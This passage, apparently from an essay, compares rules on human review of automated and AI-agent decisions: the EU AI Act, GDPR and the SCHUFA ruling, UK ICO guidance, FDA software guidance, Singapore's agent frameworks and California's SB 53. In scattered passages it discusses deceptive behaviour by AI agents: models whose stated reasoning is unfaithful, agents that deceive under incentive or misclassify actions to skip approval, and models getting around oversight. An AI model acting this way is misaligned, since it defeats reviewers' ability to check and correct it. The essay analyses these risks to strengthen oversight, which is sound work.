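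The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. If each of them would wrongly confirm one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, one false match in 100 gets past both. With what the nuclear handbook calls high dependence, about one in 18 does. Two people who look at the same blurred photograph and the same high confidence score could easily be that dependent, even if they work separately. The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

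None of this applies yet, because amendments adopted in summer 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules, which were due to start that August. According to the amending regulation (EUR-Lex), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission may also limit Article 14 for some regulated products if other EU law protects people equally well.

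The amendments also weakened a related duty on staff understanding of AI. Organisations must support that understanding but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An employer could meet the duty by running a course, without ever finding out whether its reviewers can recognise an error.

### "Meaningful" involvement in decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank or employer can avoid this limit by having a person make the final decision, so it has a reason to add a human signature whether or not that improves the decision.

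Regulators have responded by requiring human involvement to be meaningful. In a 2019 summary of British and European guidance, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should weigh all the available input data and consider additional factors. Few other rules call for reviewers to look beyond the machine's own output.

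According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO may treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Cigna's doctors, who signed denials in bulk, would probably have failed this test if it had applied to them.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a case in which people formally made the decision but a machine's score usually determined the outcome. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made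 the decisions.

The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's position in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The judges were concerned that treating only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in the law. The bank would have to explain the refusal but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score, while SCHUFA would know but have no duty to explain. The engineer with the invoice page is in much the same position as the bank, since her name is on the approval but the agent chose what she saw.

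The CJEU's test concerns how much the machine's output influences the decision, not whether the output is accurate. A reviewer who nearly always agrees with the machine may therefore be drawing strongly on its output, whether she is careless or the machine is usually right. But the court set no percentage, so it is unclear how often a reviewer must disagree before the decision counts as hers.

The ruling gives duties to whoever produces the score, but it doesn't make anyone a better reviewer. The producer needs a legal ground for automated decisions and must provide safeguards. On some of those grounds, the safeguards include the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. The same reasoning could plausibly cover an AI agent that ranks job applicants for a manager who nearly always accepts its ranking. It would not cover most of what coding agents do, such as deleting an access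 check, because those actions are not decisions about a particular person.

### The UK's version

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026).

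The Act also makes it easier to use fully automated decisions. Organisations may generally make them if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits apply where the decisions involve sensitive data, such as health records. An employer can therefore admit that its decisions get no real human review instead of pretending that they do.

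The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, explains what would count as meaningful human review of automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer must have the training to understand the system, the authority to change the outcome, and the relevant data. The review has to happen before the decision affects anyone, and the organisation should keep a record of it. Helping to design the system doesn't count as meaningful review.

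The ICO also says that occasional spot checks are not enough, because some people's decisions would then get no review. Data protection law gives each person a right, so checking one applicant's rejection does not help another applicant whose rejection nobody read. A safety analyst might disagree with the ICO, since random checks can reveal a problem that affects thousands of cases.

Most of the employers the ICO contacted for *Meaningful human involvement* believed that their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that they were using it to make solely automated ones. In one case study, the software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can read every candidate's answers and has been trained to review them all, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts these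 rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button.

This manager had the evidence, the authority and the right instructions, so she would have met a rule that required only the ability to judge. The ICO instead looks at what she did with each candidate. That is closer to a test of performance, but it measures her effort rather than her accuracy. If she read every answer carefully and still rejected the wrong people, her involvement would count as meaningful to the ICO.

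EPIC, an American privacy group, called the focus on decisions without meaningful human involvement a "massive loophole". It fears that a person could press a button while the software makes all the decisions that matter. On the ICO's reading, the rules would still apply if the person pressed the button without thinking. EPIC's concern is still reasonable in practice, because a rejected applicant cannot easily find out how long anyone spent on the decision. The ICO's own *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

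The guidance could also change. It was a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year. Ministers can also make regulations that define what counts as meaningful. The Act already sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services, whose decisions are exempt from the limits on "entirely automated" processing if a person merely has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them.

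### Clinicians and the basis of a recommendation

American medical law gives software makers a direct benefit for enabling human review. Since 2016, some software that advises clinicians has not counted as a medical device, so its makers avoid the Food and Drug Administration's device rules. One condition is that the software should enable the clinician to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The law firm Hooper Lundy quotes the full wording.

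The FDA explains the condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. According to the National Law Review, makers should describe the software's inputs, methods, data sources, validation and limitations in plain language, and its output should include information about the particular patient.

Under this rule, the maker must intend the software to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, but doesn't have to show that they do so or that they notice when the basis is wrong. The law therefore treats the review as reducing risk, and removes a layer of regulation, without requiring evidence of how often clinicians catch errors. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the mammography tools that misled radiologists in experiments would not qualify.

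"Independently" describes the clinician's review, not the source of her evidence. Much of what she reviews is an account from the software or its maker. But she can also examine the patient and order tests, so she often has better independent evidence than the engineer does.

Time affects whether a reviewer can use the evidence. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA holds that software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review. Process safety analysts apply a similar rule when they give no credit for an operator's response to an alarm if the operator has too little time to respond. But the FDA has not said which decisions are time-critical, and Covington criticises the guidance for not addressing AI.

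That silence matters because a language model can give a clear explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found models' written reasoning is not always faithful to the process behind it. A clinician can check a recommendation that follows a published guideline by reading the guideline, but a clinician who reviews a model's explanation may not be seeing the real basis for its recommendation.

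Software used to have to offer a list of options to be exempt from FDA requirements, but the agency now also won't enforce those requirements against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation. A single answer may be easier to accept without thinking, although a ranked list could have much the same effect.

### Singapore's rules for agents

Most of these rules were written before agents came into wide use, or were written for other software. In January 2026, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced a government framework written specifically for agents and called it the first of its kind. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May. It is guidance, so firms don't have to follow it.

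IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It advises organisations to choose checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also says automation bias has become a bigger concern as agents have become more capable, and recommends regular audits of whether human oversight is still effective. IMDA's guidance is the only one of these official texts that clearly recommends checking reviewers' performance.

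The May version adds advice to monitor how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. Both are easy to measure, but an audit with planted harmful requests gives much stronger evidence of how often reviewers catch such requests.

Checkpoints also work only if something recognises when an agent has reached one. IMDA's triggers for approval include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-set limits. If the agent decides whether an action is high-stakes, it controls whether the reviewer gets a request. The invoice agent might have classified deleting the access check as routine. A separate program that classifies actions by their effects would avoid this.

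Experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 addressed the source of the evidence more directly. Bengio and colleagues' report is one half of the resulting *Singapore Consensus*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The report describes human oversight as structured decisions at defined points, matched to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Under its principles, monitoring must run independently of the agent "rather than rely on its own reporting", tampering with logs should be detectable, and an agent must not be able to interfere with the controls that stop it. Together, these principles would give a reviewer something to compare with the agent's account.

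The report recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. That would save reviewers' attention for the requests that need it, but the firm would have to measure reliability from independent records rather than the agent's own reports. Even if 300 examined actions showed no sign of harm, the true rate could still be about one in 100. A good record on routine work is also weak evidence of how the agent will behave when it has an incentive to deceive, as Xu and colleagues' tests showed.

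Bengio and colleagues say that the *Consensus* is not a policy document, so nobody has to comply with it. Its recommendations address compromised, misused and malfunctioning agents, but not agents that effectively pursue goals their developers did not intend. The same approvals might not stop an agent that was trying to get past them.

### Disclosure by frontier developers

The companies that build the most capable models face different rules, which mostly concern how they manage risk and what they tell the public. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must keep assessing and reducing serious risks after a model is on the market. They must also assign responsibility for overseeing those risks (to a board committee, for instance) and for providing assurance that their safeguards are adequate.

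This is human oversight of a company, not of each action a model takes. A board committee can ask whether the code reviewers are effective, but the code of practice doesn't set a minimum share of problems they must catch. Under its provisions on evidence, signatories should have qualified outside evaluators test their models in addition to testing internally, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available.

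California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, how they use outside assessors, and how they decide whether their safeguards are adequate before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally could get around oversight. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

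SB 53 doesn't require a developer to use human review for any particular decision, or to show that its review works. A developer could comply by saying that senior staff approve each release. From a description like OpenAI's, the public can learn who is responsible, but not how often such people notice flaws in the evidence.

The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Like Grossman's apple seller, a developer may say little as long as it does not lie. The ban is most useful when a claim is specific enough to check. "Our reviewers caught 18 of 20 planted flaws" could be shown to be false, but almost nothing could disprove "human experts review important changes". Customers and regulators who want specific claims would have to treat their absence as a bad sign.

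### The rules compared

| Rule | What it requires of human review | What it says about the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to judge and intervene | Nothing about its source, though another article requires logs |
| GDPR, Article 22, after the SCHUFA ruling | Real influence on the decision | Gives legal duties to the producer of a decisive score |
| UK Act and ICO draft guidance | Ability, plus a genuine assessment of each case | The reviewer must consider the underlying data |
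| UK rule for the intelligence services | Presence | Nothing |
| FDA guidance | Ability to review the basis of a recommendation | The maker must describe its data and methods |
| IMDA's framework | Approval at checkpoints, with audits of whether oversight works | Recommends logs and monitoring |
| *Singapore Consensus* | Structured decisions matched to the risk | Monitoring must not rely on the agent's own reports |
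| EU code of practice | Oversight of the company's risk management | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure of how the company makes decisions | Disclosure of outside evaluators' involvement |

The texts that come closest to testing reviewers' performance or requiring independent monitoring of agents are voluntary. Lawmakers may hesitate to require a measured catch rate because there is no agreed way to measure one. But binding audit standards already require auditors to test whether a manager's review works before relying on it, so such a requirement is feasible at least where decisions are repetitive and someone can establish the right answer.

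### Green's critique and the replies

Green argues that such rules can do harm even if everyone obeys them. Some of the policies he surveyed prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override an algorithm, and some require officials' involvement to be meaningful. In his view, all three approaches assume that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, which they have not shown they can do. A government can then justify adopting an algorithm that is too inaccurate or unfair to use alone by saying that an official will correct it.

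The FDA's exemption has this structure, since the agency regulates the software less partly because a human can review its recommendations. Whether the exemption causes harm depends on how often clinicians notice bad recommendations, which the rule doesn't require anyone to check.

Green also argues that when an algorithm causes harm, oversight rules shift blame to the official who failed to override it and away from the vendor who built it and the managers who bought it. In the invoice page case, an investigator would find the engineer's name beside the approval, but would have to do more work to establish that her employer gave her forty such requests a day and a screen that left out the important fact.

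He would therefore require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to present evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case and could reject it. This process would be slow, and it suits a government buying a risk-scoring system better than a firm letting an engineer try a new coding agent. A firm could still apply the central idea by refusing to give an agent more powers until a test shows that its reviewers can handle them.

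Defenders of human review can reply that it has a purpose besides catching errors. Someone who loses a benefit or a job opportunity should be able to put her case to a person who has to listen and can change the result. The GDPR's safeguards reflect this idea by including the rights to express a view and to contest the decision. On this argument, human review could be worth requiring even if reviewers catch few errors on their own.

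Contesting a decision can also bring in independent evidence. An applicant may know that a debt on her file belongs to someone else, or that the software misread her degree. A reviewer who would not have found the mistake from the file may easily recognise it once she points it out.

However, an appeal works only if the affected person knows about the decision, has the energy to challenge it and can still benefit from a correction. If one in twenty people with a wrongful refusal appeals, even a perfect appeal process corrects only 5 per cent of the errors. An appeal process would not help with the invoice leak, because customers can't contest a change they don't know about and a correction can't undo the disclosure.

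Defenders also say that naming a human decision-maker keeps someone responsible, whereas an automated system might let everyone blame the machine. This is a good argument if the named person could have acted differently. If she lacks the time, evidence or authority to refuse approval, holding her responsible is unfair and takes pressure off the people who could improve the process. The ICO's 2019 advice recognised part of this problem, saying that reviewers should be confident they won't suffer for overriding an AI system.

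The SCHUFA ruling suggests a better way to assign responsibility. The court placed legal duties on the company that produced the score and knew how it worked, rather than asking the loan officer to examine a score she had no means of understanding. The equivalent for AI agents would be to hold the developer and the employer responsible for the evidence on the approval screen, and the reviewer responsible only for what she could reasonably have learned from it.
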